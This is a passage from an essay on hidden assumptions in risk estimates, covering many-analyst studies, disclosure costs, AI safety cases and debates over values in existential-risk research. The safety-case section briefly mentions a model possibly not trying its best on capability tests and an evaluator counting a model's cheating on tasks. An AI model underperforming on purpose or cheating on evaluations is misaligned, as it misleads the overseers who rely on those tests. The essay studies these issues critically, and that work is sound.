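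Studies in which many teams analyse the same data show how much researchers' choices affect the results. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. If only one team had published its analysis, readers would not have known how much the estimates could vary.

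Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and again got widely different answers. They then recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. Some of the rest may come from combinations of choices, which are difficult to study with only 73 teams. Still, a reader could not have used a register of those decisions to explain why one team's answer differed from another's. Running several independent analyses can reveal disagreement even when nobody can identify its cause.

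Both studies concerned past events for which researchers had plenty of data. Separate teams estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic would also have to choose their data, so their answers would probably vary more.

### What full disclosure costs

Beard and colleagues warn that biases such as overconfidence are especially harmful when an estimate is attributed to a named person. The econometrician Edward Leamer wrote that researchers rarely test a wide range of assumptions partly because the "honesty" of such tests "seems destructive". A test wide enough to be believable may show that the data support almost any conclusion. But a result is hard to rescue if its authors don't disclose a weakness and somebody else exposes it. The economists at PIK had to retract their paper after critics noticed how much its results depended on data from Uzbekistan.

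People can also demand disclosure in bad faith. Saltelli and colleagues describe how tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking, and how industry did the same when American regulators wanted stricter limits on beryllium, a toxic metal. When the White House proposed new standards for risk assessments in 2006, some critics saw an attempt to slow regulation in the name of transparency. If agencies had to resolve every listed assumption before acting, opponents could delay action indefinitely by listing more. One remedy is to require an answer only for assumptions that could change the decision.

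Some assumptions are dangerous to publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls true information that could cause harm, or help someone cause it, an information hazard. A detailed account of why an engineered pandemic is unlikely might tell an attacker which obstacle to work on. Convergence Analysis notes that the benefits of sharing such knowledge may still outweigh the risk. An analyst can publish the claim and its effect on the estimate while showing the supporting technical details only to vetted reviewers. Other readers then have to assume that the reviewers can be trusted.

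Comparing lists of assumptions made by two teams can give a rough idea of how many assumptions both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 assumptions, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's assumptions. If it has also found half of all assumptions, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in this way. The method works only if the teams search independently and every assumption is equally easy to notice. Teams with the same training will tend to find and miss the same assumptions, so the true number missing is probably larger than the estimate.

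### Safety cases for AI

AI developers face most of these drawbacks when they publish risk reports and safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers wrote them for nuclear plants and other hazardous installations long before anyone wrote one for AI.

People often argue that an AI system can't cause a certain harm because it fails tests of the necessary skill. Suppose a system fails such a test in all 300 attempts. By the rule of three, its success rate could still be as high as 1%, and a user who made 1,000 attempts might then succeed ten times. This limit assumes that the attempts are independent, that the test resembles the real task, that the system was trying to succeed, and that nobody will later give it better tools. A safety case that reports only the 300 failures leaves readers to work out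 the limit and its assumptions themselves.

The rules for scoring a test can matter as much as the results. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A developer who quoted only the lowest figure would be assuming that cheating is no evidence of ability.

Evidence that a developer withholds is harder to assess. A register of assumptions for METR's report on Anthropic, for example, would have to include METR's judgement of redacted material that outsiders cannot see.

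A safety case must also include a threshold for acceptable risk. A developer that chooses this threshold decides how much danger other people should bear for a product it profits from. Stating the threshold makes that choice visible but doesn't give anyone else a say in it.

### Who chooses the moral assumptions

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that a small and unusual group has built its own values into the definitions used in existential risk research. They say researchers should state those values and let more people choose between them.

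Cremer and Kemp's main example is Nick Bostrom's definition, which counts a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology as an existential catastrophe. That definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find this strange, but Bostrom at least states it, so they can object. Cremer and Kemp think later definitions hide the issue. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaves open what that potential is. He suggests humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is.

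A defender of Ord can answer that people don't need to agree on the best future to keep their options open. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but not for other outcomes, because calling a society a dystopia requires a judgement about which options are worth keeping. Their objection seems right, and it explains why they want to study the risks separately from the ethics of what humanity should become.

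Empirical assumptions can also affect which policies researchers consider. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp observe that Ord ranks AI as the largest risk of the century and recommends research on making it safe, but does not call for delaying or stopping its development. They suspect that this reflects an unstated belief that nobody can stop a powerful technology. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against military weather modification, which the United States had tried during the Vietnam War. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that restraint is possible, but it is weak evidence about AI, because companies expect to earn far more from AI than anyone expected to earn from military weather modification.

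Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens' assemblies debate policies meant to reduce existential risk, and that researchers survey what people around the world want from the future. Besides fairness, they argue that voters are unlikely to accept extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the prospects of a distant civilisation. They also cite research in which diverse groups solved problems better than more able but less diverse groups.

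The second reason is weaker than the first. Diversity improves a group's accuracy when its members make different mistakes, but an assembly whose members all learned about AI from the same few films might make the same one. People can also be consistently more cautious than the evidence warrants. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many experts say this about public attitudes to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, though a citizen who rejects a small risk may understand it and not want to bear it. Future generations and people in countries that hold no assembly can't vote.

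Surveys of values have their own hidden assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's test with percentages and odds showed how much the way a question is presented can change people's answers, and moral questions may be just as sensitive. *Democratising Risk* mentions a study in which the overlap between the public's intuitions and experts' arguments about existential risk depended heavily on how the survey was framed. This sensitivity is a good argument for assemblies, where members have time to ask what a question means, but the organisers still choose the speakers and the agenda.

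A citizens' assembly is better placed to choose which event to assess than to estimate its probability. Citizens can reasonably decide whether their government should try hardest to prevent the end of civilisation or the fall of most national governments. They would still need analysts to estimate how often a crisis leads to war, and to tell them if a figure such as one in fifty was a guess.
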